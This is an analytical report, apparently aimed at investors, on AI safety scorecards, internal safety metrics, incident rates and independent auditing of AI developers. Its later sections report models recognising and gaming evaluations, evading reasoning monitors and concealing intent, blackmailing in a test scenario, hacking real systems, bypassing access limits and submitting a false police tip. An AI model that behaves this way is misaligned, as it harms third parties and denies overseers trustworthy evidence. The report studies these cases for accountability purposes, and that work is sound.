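A safety score can measure a developer's promises, its disclosure, or its conduct. Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework that outside experts will test every major model, and then discloses the tests in a published report. Its conduct includes whether it gave the experts enough time and access to find a serious danger. To tell whether the developer kept its promise, a scorer has to compare the promise with the conduct.

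### Scoring promises

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, scored companies only on what they promised. They assessed twelve safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four areas, each worth a quarter of the total score: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. The researchers scored each criterion from 0%, if the framework did not mention the subject, to 100%.

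Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the researchers deliberately set a standard well above current practice in AI. Even so, a company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on each criterion would have scored 54%.

A company gets the same score whether or not it keeps its written commitments. xAI scored 75% for its commitments to report risks publicly, even though it had released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the safety report its framework led people to expect. Grok 4's results on cyberattack tests also exceeded specific danger thresholds in a draft of that framework, and the final version, published in August, omitted those thresholds.

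### Scoring disclosure

Wang and colleagues tried to find out whether 16 companies had kept their 2023 commitments to the White House. For each of 30 indicators, they searched material the companies had published by the end of 2024, and gave a company one point if they found a document showing it had met the indicator and zero if they found nothing.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which signed late, scored lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. But a company could keep most of the commitments without publishing anything, so a low score does not prove that it broke them.

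*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) explicitly measures disclosure. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, from the water used in training a model to protection for whistleblowers. The average score was just under 41 out of 100. IBM got 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each got 14. A company earns the point for disclosing its danger thresholds, however high it sets them.

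The average had been 58 in 2024, and Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Part of the fall comes from a harder test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers changed the indicators and made several harder to satisfy. They also scored a different set of companies. Some firms did become more secretive, though. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the energy it used to train a model, but in 2025 it did not.

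### Scoring conduct

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest scorecard. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used company documents, news reports, test results for the companies' models, and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic got a C+ overall, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. xAI was one of three companies to fail.

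Some of the evidence the reviewers saw comes close to showing what companies actually do, such as how models performed on outside safety tests and how companies had responded to serious incidents. But the institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are true. It does not assess how much companies spend on protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that independent tests do not always confirm what developers report, which is a reason to worry about relying on companies' reports.

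The index also gives credit for things no company promised. Its indicators include whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe, and whether it answered the institute's survey. A company could keep all its promises and still lose marks on both.

Investors who follow only the overall grades can also miss a withdrawn promise. The reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier pledges to pause, as Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Yet Anthropic's overall grade stayed at C+ from the previous edition, and Meta's rose from D to D+.

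AI Lab Watch (2025), a website by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, combined each company's promises, disclosure and conduct into one percentage. It gave the most weight to testing for dangerous abilities and to preventing AI systems from scheming against their developers. Anthropic led in July 2025 with 27%. Stein-Perlman last updated the site in September 2025.

### How the listed companies compare

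| Company | White House study | Framework study | Transparency index | AI Lab Watch | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 77% | 20% | 41 | 21% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | not scored | 3% | not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | 39 | not scored | not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 31 | 5% | D+ |
| SpaceX (xAI) | did not sign | 16% | 14 | 3% | F |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 46 | 27% | C+ |
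| *Evidence from* | *to end of 2024* | *2025* | *2025* | *July 2025* | *to June 2026* |

Microsoft's results differ most. It got full marks in the White House study for rewarding outsiders who report flaws and for marking AI-generated content, and two of three points for securing model weights. AI Lab Watch gave it 1% for risk assessment and nothing for preventing misuse. An investor could call Microsoft either a leader or negligent, depending on which scorecard they used.

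The gaps in the table matter to shareholders because Microsoft and Amazon are the two companies where outside investors could win a vote. The Future of Life Institute grades neither, and the transparency index leaves out Microsoft.

Some of the scores are also out of date. Stelling and colleagues assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, and Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind have revised their frameworks since then. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

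### Scoring one commitment

The White House commitment on model weights shows how much a score depends on judgement. Wang and colleagues reached Anthropic's score in five steps:

1. **Divide the commitment.** They turned it into three indicators: keeping the weights in a secure environment, having a programme to detect insider threats, and limiting access to staff who need it. Each counted equally, although one of them may do far more than the others to prevent a theft.
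2. **Set the standard.** The White House text asks for a "robust" insider programme, as strong as the protection for the company's most valuable secrets. The researchers accepted evidence that a programme existed.
3. **Search for evidence.** They read the company's public documents and used an AI search tool to find more.
4. **Give the marks.** Anthropic got a point for its security measures and another because its *Responsible Scaling Policy* referred to an insider programme. It got no point for limiting access. The policy described tools for managing access but did not specifically say that they restricted access to the weights.
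5. **Take the average.** Two points out of three made 67%.

Anthropic could have received a different score with no change in its security. A stricter scorer could have given it 33% by refusing the point for the insider programme, because a line in a policy does not show that the programme works. A more generous scorer could have given it 100% by assuming that the tools for managing access covered the weights.

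Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 75.6% of the marks before discussing their differences. Two people who each guessed "yes" 53% of the time would agree on about half of the marks, so the researchers' result was only about midway between chance and perfect agreement. They settled the marks they disagreed on with their co-authors.

Even the 17% average for this commitment depends on the score of one company, the data-analysis firm Palantir. The study's abstract reports 17%, which counts Palantir as zero. A table in the same study gives Palantir full marks, which raises the average to 23%.

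The researchers also had to decide how to score commitments that hardly applied to a company. Companies that made no images or audio got full marks on the watermarking commitment, which gave Anthropic 4 of its 24 points. But companies that did little model development could still get zero for not protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the model-weight commitment made little sense for some companies, and recommend that governments tailor future commitments.

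### Do the scorecards agree?

One way to compare two scorecards is to check whether they rank companies in the same order. A rank correlation of 1 means the orders are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and –1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Scorecards compared | Companies in both | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Framework study and AI Safety Index | 5 | 0.90 |
| White House study and framework study | 8 | 0.86 |
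| Transparency index and AI Safety Index | 8 | 0.79 |
| Framework study and transparency index | 6 | 0.54 |
| White House study and transparency index | 6 | –0.26 |

With so few companies, a single company can change the result. IBM ranked highest in the transparency index but lowest of the six in the White House study. Without IBM, the last correlation rises to about 0.3.

The highest figure is also less reassuring than it looks because the two scorecards share material. The Future of Life Institute took its safety framework indicators from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, though its own reviewers gave the grades.

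Investors have faced this problem before with ratings of companies' environmental and social conduct, which often disagree. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared ratings from six agencies and found an average correlation of 0.54, with pairs ranging from 0.38 to 0.71. It attributed 56% of the disagreement to agencies measuring the same subject differently, 38% to their covering different subjects, and 6% to the weight they gave each one.

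All three causes appear in the AI scorecards. Scope mostly explains IBM's results, since the transparency index gives many points for disclosures about training data and computing that the White House never asked for.

Outside assessments conflict more sharply over promises to stop developing a dangerous model because they measure different things. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an unscored comparison by a group that tests AI models, lists Google DeepMind among eight companies with conditions for halting development, but not xAI. Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind 10% and xAI 50% on a similar criterion. METR recorded whether a policy contained such a condition, while Stelling and colleagues judged how firm and complete it was. They may also have read different versions of the policies.

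Weights matter most when scores are close. Meta beat Google DeepMind by one point in the framework study, which weighted each of its four headings at 25%. If the heading on treating risks had counted for 40% and the others for 20% each, Google DeepMind would have led by about one point. Semafor reported that Google DeepMind had scored twice as high as Meta in SaferAI's October 2024 ratings. Meta's new framework presumably helped it catch up, but SaferAI had also stopped counting research papers and reports on individual models. Counting them had favoured companies that publish a lot.

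Berg and his co-authors also found that an agency with a good opinion of a company overall tended to mark it higher on specific subjects. The Future of Life Institute's expert reviewers could make the same mistake, but the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so nobody outside can check. Wang and colleagues published their reasons for every mark, as did Stelling and colleagues, so readers can spot possible sources of bias. For example, SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

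### Silence and vague promises

A company gets zero on most of these scorecards for anything it does not disclose, whatever it does in private. Google DeepMind scored 0% for incident escalation procedures in the framework study because its framework did not describe any, though Google almost certainly has them.

One reasonable defence of this rule is that shareholders cannot hold a company to a practice they have never heard of, and the company could drop it without their noticing. The defence is weaker for security, where publishing every detail would help a thief. But Wang and colleagues found that, for each of the three security indicators, at least one company had disclosed something, so the others could probably disclose more without much danger.

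The Future of Life Institute's reviewers can also use news reports and leaks, so not returning the survey does not guarantee a company any particular grade. xAI did not return the 2026 survey, the first time it had refused since the index's first edition, and its grade fell from D to F. The published grades do not show how much of that drop was due to the missing survey.

In the framework study, a vague promise ("we may") scores lower than a firm one ("we will"). When xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places in August 2025 and dropped a commitment to outside testing of its safeguards, its scores on those points fell.

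The White House study shows no clear advantage for vague promises either. Where the wording was loose, the researchers gave credit for any constructive step. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Twelve of the 16 companies got the point for advancing safety research, but only two got it for "empowering trust and safety teams", which is just as vague. The four indicators from that commitment averaged 55%, close to the overall average of 53%.

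A scorecard that measured only the share of promises kept would reward vagueness. A company that made one vague promise could easily score 100%, while a company that made fifty demanding ones and broke five would score 90%. To be fair to the second company, the scorecard would also have to report how demanding the promises were.

### Can investors use the scores?

It is unclear whether any investor or proxy adviser has used these scores to decide a vote. Stelling et al. and Wan et al. both say their work could help investors, among others.

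Scorecards can help campaigners even if no fund adopts them as a voting rule. Wang and colleagues cite Kogen's (2024) study of an older index that rates technology and telecoms companies on how well they respect users' rights. Kogen used internal documents and interviews with people from 11 companies and 14 campaign groups, and found that the index gave social movements clear and newsworthy information.

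A shareholder would usually do better to cite a single entry than a total score. Microsoft's 18% total in the framework study is easy to dispute because it depends on the choice of criteria and weights. The entry on outside audits is harder to dismiss. Microsoft got 10%, while Anthropic got 75% for promising a review of its compliance about once a year. A Microsoft investor could ask the board to make the same promise, and the directors would struggle to call it impossible because a competitor has already made it.

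## Which internal figures can measure safety performance?

A developer's own records could show whether it tested its models on time, fixed the problems it found and reported incidents promptly, which most outside scorers cannot see. Seven internal figures would cover most of this. They cannot show that a catastrophe is unlikely, and a company could improve any of them without becoming safer, so investors would need someone independent to check them.

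### Seven figures a company could publish

None of the six listed developers appears to publish the full set, though each probably has most of the records.

| Indicator | Numerator | Denominator | Data source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests finished first | Major releases that followed every promised test | All major releases | Test logs, release dates |
| Publication delay | Total days from release to published safety report | All major releases | Public dates |
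| Incident delay | Total days from incident to detection, and from detection to report | All incidents found | System logs, letters to those affected |
| Open critical findings | Critical findings the company has not yet fixed | All critical findings in the past year | Reports by testers and auditors |
| Exceptions | Major releases that departed from the framework with permission | All major releases | Approval records |
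| Safety staff | Full-time safety staff | All research and engineering staff | Payroll |
| Safety computing | Computing hours spent on safety work | All computing hours spent on research and training | Data-centre usage logs |

If a developer makes eight major releases in a year and finishes every promised test before release for six of them, it scores 75% on the first indicator. An auditor could check this from the dates in the test logs. The developer could raise its score by promising fewer tests, so it would also have to publish the list of tests and any changes to it.

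Anyone can check the delay between a model's release and its safety report, because both dates are public. The measure's weakness is that it depends on what counts as a major release. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report about three weeks later, having labelled the model experimental. The next month OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. A company that decides case by case which releases count can leave out those with late or missing reports.

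Exceptions to a company's safety framework are easy to count if managers have to sign for them. But a company that rewrites its framework needs no exceptions, so Anthropic's revision of February 2026 would not have added to the count. The count is useful only alongside a list of the commitments the company has weakened since the last report.

Banking offers some evidence that a large number of open findings is a warning sign. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, it had 31 unresolved findings from its government supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks. An AI developer could make this figure look better by downgrading a critical finding to a moderate one, or by hiring less thorough testers. An auditor could catch the downgrading by comparing the company's ratings with the testers' original ratings.

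The shares of staff and computing power devoted to safety are the weakest of the seven figures. An accountant can confirm that 200 people work in a department called "safety", but some of them may spend their time on other work, such as training a chatbot to be polite. A share also depends on the total it is measured against. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling AI systems smarter than people. Fortune reported the following year that the team responsible for this work never got that much. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, 20% of the 2023 total would have been only 4% of the company's computing power once that power had grown fivefold.

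### The injury rate at Texas City

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. The year before, the refinery had reported its lowest injury rate ever.

The injury rate mostly counted common accidents such as falls and cuts, which have different causes from explosions. On the day of the disaster, workers restarting a unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. A gauge gave a false reading and an alarm failed. The liquid overflowed into a vent stack and escaped into the open air, where it formed a vapour cloud and caught fire.

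The US Chemical Safety Board's investigation found that the same stack had released flammable material eight times in earlier years, and that the tower had run too full in most of its previous start-ups. Few of these events affected the injury rate. The board concluded that BP had misjudged the risk of a major accident because the rate was low.

In a 2010 standard, the American Petroleum Institute, an industry group, asked refineries to track both lagging and leading indicators. Lagging indicators count leaks, fires and injuries after they happen. Leading indicators give early warning by tracking whether precautions are working, for example how often a tower exceeds its safe limit or how many inspections are overdue.

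For an AI developer, incidents reveal safety problems after the fact, while unfinished tests, open findings and exceptions give early warning. The early warnings are more useful against rare disasters because their numbers can rise before anyone is hurt, but they work only if the company is tracking the right precautions. Refineries can choose theirs using decades of accident investigations, whereas an AI developer could finish every promised test and still miss a danger that nobody had thought to test for.

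### What a clean record proves

Suppose a developer has made 100 releases and none has caused a catastrophe. If every release had the same chance *p* of causing one, and the releases were independent, the chance of a clean record would be (1 – *p*)^100. Statisticians ask how large *p* could be before a clean record became surprising, which by convention means that it had only a 5% chance of happening. For *n* releases:

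1. (1 – *p*)^*n* = 0.05
2. *n* × ln(1 – *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about –3
3. For small *p*, ln(1 – *p*) is about –*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*

With *n* = 100, the upper bound is 3% per release (2.95% without the approximation). The true risk may be lower, but the record cannot rule out 3%. If the true risk of a catastrophe were 1% per release, which would be alarming, the company would still have a 37% chance of getting through 100 releases without one. It would need about 30,000 clean releases to bring the upper bound down to one in 10,000.

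A record of safe releases is less reassuring than the formula implies, because the formula treats every release as equally risky. New models are more capable than the ones in the record, so 100 safe releases of weaker models are poor evidence about the next one.

Incident counts are better evidence about failures that happen often, since a company can examine millions of conversations. The rate still depends heavily on the denominator. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests. It found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what a model did, a rate of about one incident per 47,000 transcripts.

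Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the scan missed some transcripts. Staff discovered the gap in August while gathering material for the testing group METR, and then found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The rate fell by a factor of about 2,500, to one incident per 120 million transcripts, mainly because the company had added so many transcripts from other kinds of work. A useful denominator would include only runs in which the model could have reached a real system.

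### Why model tests mislead

Developers also publish scores from safety tests. These can be misleading, though they look more objective than incident counts. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company's own warning that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval [model test] behind it". For instance, a model that refused every question about suicide would do well on a test that counted refusals, but it would fail people who needed help.

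Some safety tests measure general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined dozens of models' results on ordinary capability tests into one capability score per model, then checked how closely scores on well-known safety tests tracked it. Several tracked it closely, including tests of truthfulness and of knowledge about ethics. A developer could therefore report better safety scores every year simply because its models were becoming more capable. Investors would learn more by comparing the safety scores of models with similar capability scores.

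A harder problem is that models can often tell when someone is testing them. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which models saw a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human baseline.

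This matters only if a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, and there is direct evidence that some do. In September 2025 Anthropic found activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represented the idea of being in a fake situation. When Anthropic suppressed that activity, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, so its good results had depended partly on its suspicion that the situation was fake.

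The problem has grown since then. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, than in the previous Astra model. OpenAI also found that the new model was better in some tests at evading the monitors that read its written reasoning. A model may also recognize a test without mentioning it. TechRadar reported that Anthropic had detected internal signs of concealment in Claude Mythos Preview that did not always appear in the model's answers.

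Developers can also train a model to pass a particular test without fixing the problem elsewhere. In a 2025 experiment, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail a fictional executive in 96 of 100 runs of one scenario. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) reports that several later models had scored zero on the original test by May 2026, but that Anthropic cautioned that prior knowledge of the test could have influenced the results. Even zero blackmail attempts in 100 runs would be compatible with a true blackmail rate of 3%.

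A model can also do harm when it mistakes a real system for a test. In all four of Anthropic's hacking incidents, Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that one model attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

### A false tip to the police

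On 9 October 2026 Anthropic described further cases of its models doing things on real websites that they should not have done. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds:

- exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting sensitive forms
- working around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token
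- using link-shortening services to get past limits on a web tool

Most cases involved what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which the model works around an obstacle instead of stopping. In one evaluation, after a university's public analysis tool returned an error, Mythos Preview found a flaw in a script on the university's server and used it to finish its calculations, as Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* recounts.

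The best-known case involved a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had told to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone near the scene. Its instructions ruled out several sensitive actions but did not mention forms. The site marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it.

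Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times. So detection took 72 days and reporting took another nine. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

A developer that published only the second number would look fairly prompt. California's 15-day limit for reporting serious incidents also runs from discovery, so a company could miss an incident for months and still comply. Investors should therefore ask for both numbers. The January hacking incident took even longer to find, about seven months.

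Anthropic called the real-world impact of the October cases minimal, and a count of people harmed would probably have been zero. The cases resemble the vapour releases at Texas City, which did little damage but showed that a precaution had failed. Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which suggests that it took the cases seriously as warnings.

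Ranking Anthropic below its competitors because of these reports would be unfair. It found the incidents by searching its own records and then published them, while a company that never searched would have nothing to disclose. Companies could partly correct for this by publishing the share of incidents that outsiders noticed first. A company that finds few incidents itself but keeps hearing about them from outsiders is probably not looking hard enough.

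### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing unintended aims. Anthropic thinks the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities or to be severely misaligned in ways it has missed, and it expects its safeguards to prevent much of the remaining harm. It lists as a limitation that the models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

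Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published on 20 October. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and much less on Anthropic's training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

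An investor also needs to know why METR agreed. If a model is safe mainly because it is not yet capable enough to do great harm, that reassurance stops applying as models improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

METR also disagreed with Anthropic about a warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research. Three days before METR published this on 5 November, Anthropic had told investors only that it might soon meet its threshold. The two statements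 may refer to different versions of the threshold, but the discrepancy shows why investors might want a second opinion when a company both writes and applies its own threshold.

### Who checks, and on what terms

The financial audit is the usual model for independent checking. US law requires listed companies to have an outside accounting firm examine their annual accounts. The board's audit committee hires the firm, which is barred from owning shares in the company. Executives who mislead the auditors break the law. The firm publishes an opinion that managers cannot rewrite.

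METR has worked at Anthropic under several different arrangements, and the company has given up some of its control over what METR publishes:

| Type of check | Who pays | Access | Company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's October review | METR's donors | Internal version of the Risk Report only | Could veto or redact it |
| METR's November assessment | METR's donors | Internal data and staff interviews over about 11 weeks | Could redact anything not already public |
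| METR's team inside Anthropic, announced in October | METR's donors | Close to that of an employee | Can request removal of a few kinds of information |
| Financial audit | The company, through its audit committee | The records needed to check the accounts | Cannot change the opinion |

Anthropic made no redactions to the October review, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But readers have to trust that a harsher review would also have been published. When a company can veto publication, outsiders can't count any reviews it stopped, so they don't know what share of reviews they are seeing.

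In November Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the details would help others build dangerous models faster. That is a good reason for secrecy, and financial auditors keep their working papers private too. Investors still rely on auditors' opinions because auditors follow common standards, a federal board inspects their work and investors can sue them, but no comparable system exists for opinions about AI safety.

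The newest arrangement gives an outside evaluator the most access. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team would get access much like an employee's. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic can ask them to remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of model design, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Other evaluators get less access, such as SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, which does narrower reviews and needs permission to publish them.

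Anthropic compares this to the government examiners who work inside large banks, but by law a bank cannot send its examiners away, and they can order it to change what it does. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw its access at will, and METR would probably fail the independence rules for accountants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them.

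METR's work is still useful despite these serious objections to treating it as a regulator. METR disagreed with Anthropic in print several times in 2026. For example, its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that [the February Risk Report] did not adequately support its conclusion. And Anthropic found its fourth hacking incident only because it was preparing transcripts for METR.

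METR's funding avoids one weakness of financial audits, which is that the company pays its auditor, who may fear losing a valuable client. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding huge debts. METR takes no fee but accepts free use of AI models from the companies it assesses, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It still has a reason to avoid offending these companies, because it would struggle to do good work without their cooperation.

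The terms on which auditors work seem to affect how truthfully they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the result does not show how much was due to payment alone.

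A similar fund for AI would need many companies to join, and companies have so far set their own conditions for taking part. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, but only through the interfaces that outside developers use, with some safety filters relaxed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The companies did not have to approve the report, but each could redact information or drop out without METR disclosing it. UA.News lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI as signatories of a White House agreement on independent evaluation, but not Microsoft or Amazon.

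METR (2026) favours regular assessments of a whole company over a check at each release. Regular assessments suit dangers that arise while staff are using a model internally, which may be months before customers can buy it. But if a company has promised to finish certain tests before release, a check is still needed at release.

No single kind of assessor could check all seven figures well. An accounting firm could compare release dates with test logs, count exceptions and trace a sample of incidents from the first system record to the final report. Accountants already do limited work like this, reporting what they find without giving an overall opinion. A technical evaluator would have to judge whether a test for biological weapons was any good, or whether a "critical" finding deserved a lower rating, because accountants could not. If the board's audit committee hired both for a fixed term,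 managers could not end their access after an unwelcome report.
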